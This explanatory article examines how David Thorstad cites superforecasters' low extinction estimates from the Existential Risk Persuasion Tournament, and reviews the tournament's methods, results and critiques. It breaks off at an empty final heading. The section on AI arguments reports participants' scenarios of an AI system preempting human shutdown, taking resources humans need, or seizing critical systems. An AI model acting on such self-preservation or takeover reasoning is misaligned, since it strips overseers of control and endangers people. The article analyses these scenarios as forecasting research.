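# David Thorstad on superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

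## What the tournament asked and what it found

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and then tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the participants were specialists in nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and other large risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with answers due within a year or two. The superforecasters thought extinction far less likely than the specialists did, and both groups' estimates changed very little after months of argument.

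David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has cited the superforecasters' figures in a dispute with effective altruists. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and some of them give priority to preventing human extinction. In *Blog update*, a 2023 introduction to his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad sympathizes with much of their philosophy, including maximizing expected value, but doubts that humanity faces a high existential risk. The superforecasters' estimates matter to the dispute because they are well below those of prominent effective altruists and come from people who have forecast other events accurately.

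Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, recalled in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that the idea for the tournament dates from 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI alone at one in ten. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Many people quoted Ord's numbers, but they came from only one person. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified superforecasters, could find no large survey that asked the same people the same questions about every risk, so they applied for a grant to run one.

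### Participants and questions

Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results and FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mistakenly swap the two numbers. Hadshar's own table counts answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 in her text.

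The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. Some had earned the label in a 2015 study, and others had been top performers in the company's later contests. To find experts, FRI advertised and wrote to university departments, research labs and organizations working on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then judged which of them were experts and on which topics. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, and many of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

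In the tournament's results, a domain expert is an expert answering a question about their own field, so some of the expert figures come from small groups. About 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI. Williams counts 14 specialists in biological risk, and Karger recalls about ten in nuclear risk.

There were 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Every participant had to answer the ones about the largest risks and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the biggest AI training run would cost by 2024. FRI spent about six months on the wording, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from a nuisance to human extinction. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the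 human population below 5,000, which could leave a few thousand survivors.

### Four stages of forecasting

Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate and revision. In the last stage, the merged teams looked at one another's forecasts and could revise again.

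Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words. Each team also compiled a wiki page for a question, giving the best case for the team's median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on questions resolving by 2024 and 2030. Questions about 2100 resolve too late for such prizes, so on the long-run questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer.

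### The medians

FRI reports each group's median, the middle forecast, with half of the members above it and half below. An average would have given a few extreme answers great influence. One superforecaster initially put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the group's final median was 0.0001%. In a group of 88, that answer would raise the average by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is about 2,500 times the median.

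The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together, and Hadshar gives those for AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The all-cause figures answer a question of their own and are not sums of the separate risks. The expert column also mixes two groups, since experts from every field supplied the all-cause medians and only AI specialists supplied the AI ones. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that experts in general blame AI for half of the danger. (Karger at one point in the interview quotes 6% and 1% as the AI figures. Those are the all-cause medians.)

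Even the lower estimates are not especially reassuring. Karger remarked that a 1% chance of extinction within 80 years is a large number, and Thorstad, replying to a reader of *Blog update*, wrote that a risk of that size should frighten people. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. They also thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but much less likely to cause human extinction.

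In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. As ratios, though, the two differences were similar. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5% and superforecasters at about 0.07%, a sevenfold difference, compared with eightfold on AI. (The difference was a hundredfold on engineered pathogens, which FRI covered in a separate survey.) The ratio matters to someone who multiplies a probability by the harm a disaster would do, and the percentage-point difference matters to someone who wants to keep total risk under a limit such as 5%.

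The ratio of the AI experts' median forecast to the superforecasters' also shrinks for later dates. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), about 37 times for 2050, and about eight times for 2100.

Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, for which past events provide a usable base rate. Both groups put the probability at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't simply inflate every small probability.

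Participants who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pathogens and nuclear war. This could reflect temperament or a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. It could also be sound reasoning, if participants expected advances in AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely. Karger thinks the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

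A side experiment gives a reason not to rely heavily on the absolute size of these numbers. FRI put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median forecasts were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the two main groups. The researchers then showed the same people the true odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The medians dropped to one in 30 million and one in 15 million. Some of the drop was probably anchoring, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one that remained. An FRI employee, commenting under the announcement, expected a weaker effect on experts with settled views and on superforecasters used to thinking in probabilities, but FRI had not tried the experiment on either group at the time of Karger's interview.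 The comparison between experts and superforecasters is more reliable than the percentages themselves, since both groups answered in the same format.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The experts' median forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, almost entirely because the experts' median fell, but that median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that this amounts to much persuasion. The news of those months may have reassured the experts, and about half of them dropped out, against about a fifth of the superforecasters, so any comparison of early and late forecasts is unreliable.

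Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence for four months should have come closer to agreement than that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants sought support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because a forecast about 2100 would never be proved wrong in time to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. This is decent evidence about the worried participants, but it does less to explain why the superforecasters kept to their views.

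Participants offered more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by the time it came. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind about something so complicated in a comment thread. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion ended there. Karger has said that FRI should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

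### What the two sides argued about AI

According to Hadshar's summary of the team wikis, participants thought they disagreed partly about whether very capable AI would arrive in time to matter. Doubters said that the gains from building larger models might run out, so that progress would need new breakthroughs, and that people had a poor record of predicting advanced AI. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected and that AI systems might start improving themselves.

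Participants also debated how AI could kill nearly everyone. Skeptics thought the logistics would be close to prohibitive because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would have little reason to spend resources reaching them, and humans would defend themselves. The more worried participants listed possible means, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an attempt might need to succeed only once. Some skeptics replied that AI would bear humans no ill will, or could look for resources in space. But several of the scenarios require no ill will. A system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, use up resources that humans need to live, or cool the planet because its hardware runs better that way.

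The teams also argued over whether people would stay in control. Optimists expected AI safety research to grow, with help from AI, and expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Pessimists thought safety research was falling behind and that people would hand AI control of critical systems because that would be much more efficient.

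The point about remote survivors explains less of the numerical gap than some of the other arguments, because it concerns only the step from catastrophe to extinction, where the groups were fairly close. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is about 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25%. This comparison is rough, since a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view. Most of the disagreement was over whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

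Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only some of the gap between the groups' extinction forecasts. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a list of test results, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. After the tournament, FRI also asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor. Under this assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from about nine to six, so most of the gap remained.

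The gap between the groups narrowed further when they assumed that, at some point by 2070, world output would rise within a single year to more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said only 3%. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, economic growth was one of the subjects the groups disagreed about most. AI experts gave a 25% chance of growth that fast before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suspects that this difference is close to the root of the disagreement about risk. Both groups expected impressive machines, but the superforecasters expected the world to adopt them gradually and under regulation.

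## Thorstad's case that extinction estimates are too high

In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad examines the evidence for well-known estimates of existential risk. Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change. Parts 6 to 8 cover AI, and in them he criticizes a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power at humanity's expense. He cites the superforecasters later, when he discusses biological risk. Someone could also cite their AI forecasts against higher estimates, since Ord's one in ten is about 26 times their 0.38%, but Thorstad's own case on AI consists of objections to particular arguments. In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Thorstad described papers against two of these arguments. One is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate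 until it far exceeds ours. The other is the argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to almost any goal.

Thorstad finds that leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%, which he considers "a bit too high". The highest estimate is Ord's, at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

### An argument about the burden of proof

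In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a claim as striking as Ord's needs strong evidence, and that specialists in biosecurity and public health have given about a dozen reasons to doubt it. Anyone who defends the claim therefore needs to give a detailed argument that overcomes those doubts. If Ord and others have not done so, Thorstad argues, readers should stay close to the low probability they started with, though he does not calculate an estimate of his own.

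Much depends on that starting probability. Thorstad points out that most events have almost no chance of ending humanity, and that the chance can be one in 10 billion or far smaller. He also cites evidence about disease. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. The great plagues killed between a quarter and half of the people in the regions they struck, but those societies recovered, as Ord himself says.

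In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the bioethicists Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert asked Thorstad why a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe should be more surprising than 1 in 600. He cited the same base rates and added that humans are numerous and widely scattered, can make vaccines, and can shelter in nuclear submarines.

Thorstad gave another reason for starting with a low estimate. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all turned out to be unlikely to kill everyone when they were studied. Concern then moved to future biotechnology and AI, where there is the least evidence to study, a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Pierson replied that this may be reasonable, because if the risks that can be studied are small, most of whatever danger remains must come from those that can't. Thorstad agreed, but said that ruling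 out the familiar dangers should also lower the estimate of total risk.

The finding that asteroids are unlikely to kill us is only weak evidence about pathogens, unless the same bad habits of thought produced both worries. Thorstad suspects such habits, and compares the warnings to the boy who cried wolf. But he also credits effective altruists with showing that nuclear war probably would not cause extinction, so their methods can produce reassuring answers. His argument from base rates is stronger.

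### Ord's evidence for 1 in 30

Part 13 reviews the evidence in Ord's chapter on pandemics. Ord describes experiments that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, and he lists escapes from laboratories. He concludes that even the most secure labs are not safe enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as the 1918 flu. Thorstad answers that a pandemic like that of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. He notes that a thousand-page report on this kind of research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, never mentions existential risk. The largest death toll it models is 80 million, or about 1% of humanity.

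Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons program, which had 9,000 scientists and reportedly at least 20 tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little the program achieved, and quotes a specialist who judged that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord gives only one sentence to his suggestion that states might one day build a pathogen that threatens everyone, as a deterrent. Thorstad thinks states that already have nuclear weapons would have little use for one.

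On small groups, Ord argues that as biotechnology gets cheaper, the people able to cause a pandemic will come to include some who want to. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin and VX gas and tried to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult sought to destroy humanity. His more important objection is that Ord didn't need to establish a motive. Ord needed to show that advances in biotechnology would give such a group the means, but he instead asks what would happen if they did.

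Several people objected when Vasco Grilo, who shares many of Thorstad's doubts, reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum. Steven Byrnes pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have data on it yet. The same problem applies to judging future weapons programs by a Soviet one that used 1980s science. Grilo answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, so the net effect isn't obvious, though he guessed that the risk would rise.

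Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a government advisory board on biology, sided with Thorstad. He argued that an attacker would need a large and sophisticated system to spread a biological agent, which is why the Soviets made agents by the ton. Jeff Kaufman replied that a contagious pathogen spreads itself. He said a small release could start an outbreak of a pathogen that is too infectious to stop, or of one that, like a worse HIV, infects people unnoticed for years before it harms them.

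Thorstad shows convincingly that the passages he examines don't justify an estimate of 1 in 30 over one of, say, 1 in 300. That leaves open how low the probability should be. His base rates describe diseases that nobody designed to kill, so they are weaker evidence about engineered ones.

### The superforecasters' figures on pathogens

JWS, a commenter on Thorstad's reposted piece, says the tournament appears in Part 11. There Thorstad cites the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, which fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it. Williams gives the final medians of the superforecasters and the biorisk experts.

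| Outcome by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 333 times the superforecasters' 0.01% and 3.3 times the experts' 1%. The comparison is loose, because Ord's figure also covers a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves survivors. Thorstad and Williams also give different end dates for Ord's estimate, 2100 and 2120 respectively.

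These differences could account for most of Ord's disagreement with the experts. If the yearly risk were constant, ending the period in 2100 would lower Ord's figure to about 2.7%. His figure for extinction alone would then match the experts' if a little over 60% of the risk he had in mind was collapse without extinction. That is possible, since he thinks collapse makes up most of the risk from natural pandemics. To match the superforecasters' figure, collapse would have to make up more than 99% of the risk, so the superforecasters do disagree with him about engineered pathogens.

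The superforecasters disagree with the experts mainly about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median for extinction is about 1% of their median for a catastrophe, while the experts' is a third. The two groups' ratios were much closer for AI. This rough comparison fits Thorstad's view well, since he praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19 but doubts that a pandemic could cause human extinction.

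The estimates for natural pandemics support Thorstad's case less well. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and Thorstad says Ord gives no real argument for this figure. But the experts' median for extinction is also 1 in 10,000, and the superforecasters' is about 1 in 56,000, both far higher than 1 in 10 billion.

The superforecasters also give no reasons for their forecasts of extinction from pathogens. FRI feared that discussing how a pathogen might kill everyone would produce dangerous information, so it kept those questions out of the debates and put them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for explanations. Thorstad complains that effective altruists have refused on the same grounds to tell him what the threat is. He faults Ord for offering a number without an argument, but the superforecasters'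 0.01% has no written argument either.

The participants debated the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, which the superforecasters put at 4% and the experts at 10.25%. Thorstad makes some of the same points, such as the difficulty of making a pathogen lethal enough and the poor military value of a weapon that nobody can aim.

The low level of superforecasters' forecasts is better evidence for Thorstad than their fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, which may have had several causes. Some superforecasters may have lowered their forecasts because they heard the case for extinction in the related debates and rejected it. But both groups also cut their forecasts of extinction from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten, which suggests that months of forecasting had made people more willing to give very small numbers. Dropouts may also have affected the result, since 89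 superforecasters answered the first survey and only 73 answered the last.

### Which experts are skeptical

JWS objected that Thorstad had mentioned only half of the result. The superforecasters' median fell, but the biorisk experts' median rose from 0.7% to 1%. Thorstad was arguing that experts doubt the risk, and JWS thought it selective to cite the non-experts and leave out the people the tournament called experts. JWS added that the gap between 1% and 3.3% hardly shows deep skepticism.

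The objection is fair, and the experts' 1% is at the bottom of the range that Thorstad considers too high. But he could reasonably reply that the rise means very little, because 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and only seven answered the last, so the median could have moved because of who dropped out. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. He could also say that the expert sample partly reflects the opinions he is criticizing. Grilo pointed out that about 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

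That last reply has limits. The 42% covers experts from every field, and the share among the biorisk experts could be higher or lower. Attending a meetup might make someone worry about extinction, but people who already worry about it have more reason to attend. And disqualifying the experts over these ties would remove a piece of evidence against Thorstad, but it wouldn't support his claim that experts are skeptical.

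A stronger reply comes from the experts' other answers. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038. So the experts expected fewer large attacks, even though they thought extinction was a hundred times more likely. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The experts may also have placed most of the danger after 2050. If they failed to connect their extinction forecasts with their attack forecasts, their 1% estimate deserves less weight.

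Thorstad writes that "most experts" are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim, meaning mainstream specialists rather than the tournament's recruits. He has in mind people such as Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks and expect any real attack to use an imperfect strain and crude methods. The commenter ClimateDoc looked in Part 10 for the support for "most" and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Thorstad regarded the claim as uncontroversial and asked Laas to say so publicly. JWS replied that Thorstad should provide the evidence, especially since he often accuses effective altruists of overconfidence.

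Thorstad may well be right about what most specialists think, but a dozen people are too few to establish it. The passages he quotes also don't quite address Ord's claim. Jefferson and her colleagues describe the most likely attack, and someone could accept their account and still give a 1% chance to something far worse by 2100. The government report doesn't mention extinction, which could mean either that its authors thought the chance negligible or that they never considered it. To settle the matter, a survey would have to ask a broad sample of biosecurity specialists about extinction. In FRI's later survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year, but that is a much milder outcome than extinction.

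### An estimate or a ground for doubt

Thorstad rarely gives probabilities of his own. In a forum comment about his academic papers, he explains that his arguments don't justify any particular number, and that he prefers to let readers judge how badly the opposing arguments fare. As a further reason, he told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast combines a signal from the truth with random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. Because the signal is weak for the distant future, he thinks people should ignore almost any forecast he made about it, but he expects they would take it seriously.

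A commenter called calebp complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimate far too high without offering another, and asked for a starting probability, the evidence that should move it, and a final figure. Another reader pointed out that Thorstad had cited expert doubt as his reason for starting with a low probability. Calebp then conceded that the post was more reasonable than it had seemed and that the request had probably asked too much, but still could not see what evidence Ord had overlooked.

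Thorstad's decision to cite the superforecasters looks odd given his view of forecasting. In the interview, Pierson reminded him of both groups' forecasts of extinction from all causes, and of surveys in which the public gave figures just as high. She asked whether all these people were wrong, and he replied, "More or less." He said their answers varied widely, as he would expect if they were mostly noise, and that skill at predicting events a year or two ahead is no evidence of skill over much longer periods. He also said that averaging such answers pushes the result up. This is much less of a problem for FRI's medians.

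Thorstad's own estimate implies that the superforecasters are too pessimistic. The hosts recalled him saying on another podcast that, if he had to give a number for existential risk, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. That is roughly 1 in 600, or 0.17%, about a sixth of the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes. So he can't be relying on them for an estimate of the total risk, and it would be strange if he trusted their 0.01% for pathogens while dismissing their 1% for all causes. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophe, while warning that they may be wrong.

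Thorstad can still use the figures consistently as a ground for doubt. Many effective altruists respect forecasting records, so they ought to be troubled that forecasters with excellent records put the risk hundreds of times lower than Ord does. But the same readers may give weight to the biorisk experts' 1%, and Thorstad can't ask them to accept one group's forecast and dismiss the other's merely because he prefers the lower number. If they discard both, they are left with the argument about the burden of proof. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that his disagreement with effective altruists is entirely about prior probabilities, and that by an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one.

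Even if the superforecasters were right about pathogens, Thorstad would need more arguments to win the wider dispute over where charitable money should go. Longtermists, who think our actions matter most for their effects on the far future, sometimes argue that reducing existential risk does ten or fifteen orders of magnitude more good than helping people now. Replacing Ord's 1 in 30 with 0.01% reduces that difference by about two and a half orders of magnitude. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros", and he expects to remove the rest with other arguments, for example that the future population may be far smaller than longtermists assume.

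## Objections about the superforecasters' knowledge and incentives

Thorstad can cite the superforecasters' figures as a reason for doubt only if those figures deserve some deference, and many people think they don't. Most of these critics were writing about the tournament, usually its AI forecasts, not Thorstad. JWS and Pierson did address him, but they mainly questioned how he treated the forecasts. Thorstad shares one of the critics' main objections, that skill at predicting next year's events is no evidence of skill over much longer periods.

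### A record built on short-run questions

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. When it announced the tournament's results, the Forecasting Research Institute credited them only with accuracy "over short time horizons". Human extinction by 2100 would be a distant and unprecedented event, so nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like it.

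A good record may also be weak evidence of accuracy about very small probabilities. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event's true probability is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the error adds an average penalty of (*p* − *q*)². Suppose the AI experts' 3% is correct. A forecast of 0.38% would then add a penalty of about 0.0007, less than a third of the penalty for forecasting 45% on the toss of a fair coin. Someone could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight about every unlikely event and still have an excellent record.

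The average penalty is the same for saying 3% when the truth is 0.38% as for saying 0.38% when the truth is 3%, so this doesn't yet show that superforecasters go too low. But in a short series of questions, the lower forecaster will often score better by luck. If 20 independent events each have a 3% chance, there is a 54% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said 0.38% outscores someone who said 3%. One critic of the tournament compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. A defender of the superforecasters replied that if the bias made their long-run forecasts worthless, people with no practice would have to do better, which is hard to believe. He still gave their long-run forecasts less weight than their short-run ones.

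In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there is very little research on how well anyone forecasts rare events. If people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether 1% or one in a million was the better answer. If people can't distinguish such numbers, he said, the true risk may be lower than the forecasts. Experts have this problem too, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) didn't select them for accuracy. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the short-run questions that FRI has scored.

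### What participants knew about AI

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote that many of them saw its recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who had followed the field through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with powerful AI always about 30 years away. But he could not get his colleagues to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI system could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they began to think the problem might be solvable.

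McCluskey partly blamed the format. He thought the discussion added little after the first couple of weeks, but it continued for nearly three months, and the organizers encouraged people to spread their attention over many questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few, such as when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

Another participant agreed that the debate was shallow, but thought that most of the AI-concerned side had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with its more substantial critics. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much that he didn't, and suspected that many of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind". If these accounts are right, the experts' 3% estimate also deserves less trust.

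Some superforecasters did know the field. One, who has a doctorate in machine learning, argued that the world's governments would lack the means to exterminate humanity even if they all conspired to do it, that an AI system would need people to maintain its power plants until it had machines to replace them, and that society adopts new technology slowly. Personal computers, for example, took decades to show up in productivity statistics. But the first argument is about extinction, and the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Another superforecaster thought it would be extremely hard to reduce humanity to 5,000 people but still agreed with the experts' estimate of 3%, to allow for methods nobody has thought of yet.

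Commenters on the results also disagreed about which knowledge matters. One argued that non-experts can forecast geopolitics because they have read about it all their lives and can look up how often similar events have happened, whereas AI is technical and has few precedents. Another answered that extinction by AI would involve a struggle between humans and machines. Building language models doesn't make someone an expert on weapons or on how states respond to threats. Both points seem right to me about different steps in the forecast, and neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly qualified on every step.

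Thorstad cites the tournament on pathogens, and on that subject the problem was a lack of debate. A biology expert who took part recalled giving a higher risk than the superforecasters because of advances in synthetic biology, but failing to convince them, partly because of the rules against sharing dangerous information. The superforecasters' 0.01% may therefore be too low because they never heard the arguments for a higher risk. They might also have heard those arguments and rejected them, as they mostly did on AI.

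### What the prizes rewarded

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about prize money would always put its probability at zero. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed rewarding people for intersubjective forecasts, which are predictions of what other forecasters will say. FRI did this for the questions that resolve after 2030.

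Each participant gave three answers to such a question: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. FRI paid only for the two predictions.

A participant might believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but expect the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. She can report 10% as her belief, since no money depends on it. If FRI scores her prediction of the superforecasters' median by deducting the square of her error in percentage points, and the median is 0.4%, she loses 92 points by predicting 10%, 21 by compromising at 5%, and none by predicting 0.4%. She earns most by predicting 0.4%, however sure she is that the superforecasters are wrong.

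The method can still reveal what people think is true if they expect the other group to be accurate, because their best guess at that group's answer is then also their best guess at the truth. Karger warned that the choice of group matters, since someone predicting what a random New Yorker will say about a complex topic might just answer 50%. The method also fails for anyone who believes they understand something the group has missed, as many people worried about AI do.

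FRI's headline medians, including the superforecasters' 0.38%, come from participants' own stated beliefs, which were not paid for, so nobody gained money by moving their answer toward the crowd. Predicting other people's answers may still have influenced those beliefs indirectly, since someone who has just worked out that others will say 0.4% may feel less sure of 10%. But participants also had to predict the experts' higher answers, so the influence could have been upward or downward.

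The lack of payment is a more serious problem, because it left participants free to answer carelessly. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded for being close to the truth, and a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded one. The tournament's headline figures on extinction also come from unrewarded answers. That makes the superforecasters' and experts' estimates less reliable, but it doesn't show that either group's figures are too low.

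### Why the best guessers gave lower figures

In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall.

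The Forecasting Research Institute lists this pattern, the tournament's larger sample and its rewards for forecasters among the reasons to prefer the tournament's figures to those of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that estimated a much higher risk from AI. The larger sample is a fair reason, but the rewards are a weaker one because they didn't apply to people's own beliefs. Samotsvety also has a strong forecasting record, so a strong record doesn't always go with a low estimate of AI risk.

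Predicting other people's opinions well is weak evidence of being right about extinction. Someone who assumes that others think much as they do will predict the superforecasters well if their own estimate is low, and badly if it is high. The superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and no better at predicting the experts. FRI acknowledges that the superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A fairer test would score people only on how well they predicted the group they didn't belong to.

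Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for events decades away. The expert result also rests on very few people, since a fifth of about 30 AI specialists is about six.

### Fading effort and loose selection

Several participants described poor discussions. One said he wasn't really a superforecaster, though he believed FRI had counted him as one. He wrote that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Others said they lost motivation as the months passed. But one participant remembered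 detailed, well-supported explanations from several teammates, and plenty of discussion of AI that didn't change people's minds.

The complaints about selection probably apply more to the experts. FRI recruited them partly by advertising, and many had ties to effective altruism. One software engineer with no forecasting experience applied after seeing the tournament on a blog and was surprised to be accepted. He assumed that FRI had counted him as an expert, though he didn't consider himself a specialist in existential risk.

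A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10%, and a similar estimate by Carlsmith, as a ceiling. The background material for the question mentioned both, and people may not have wanted to look more extreme than the best-known pessimists. But a ceiling of 10% can't explain the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or even the experts' median of 3%. Someone who believed 30% and wrote 10% would still be in the upper half of either group, so the median wouldn't change. If the published estimates influenced people in some other way, they are at least as likely to have raised the superforecasters' forecasts. Another commenter counted seven earlier estimates in the material, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that these had anchored the experts, whose first median was 6%.

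### Scott Alexander's 33%

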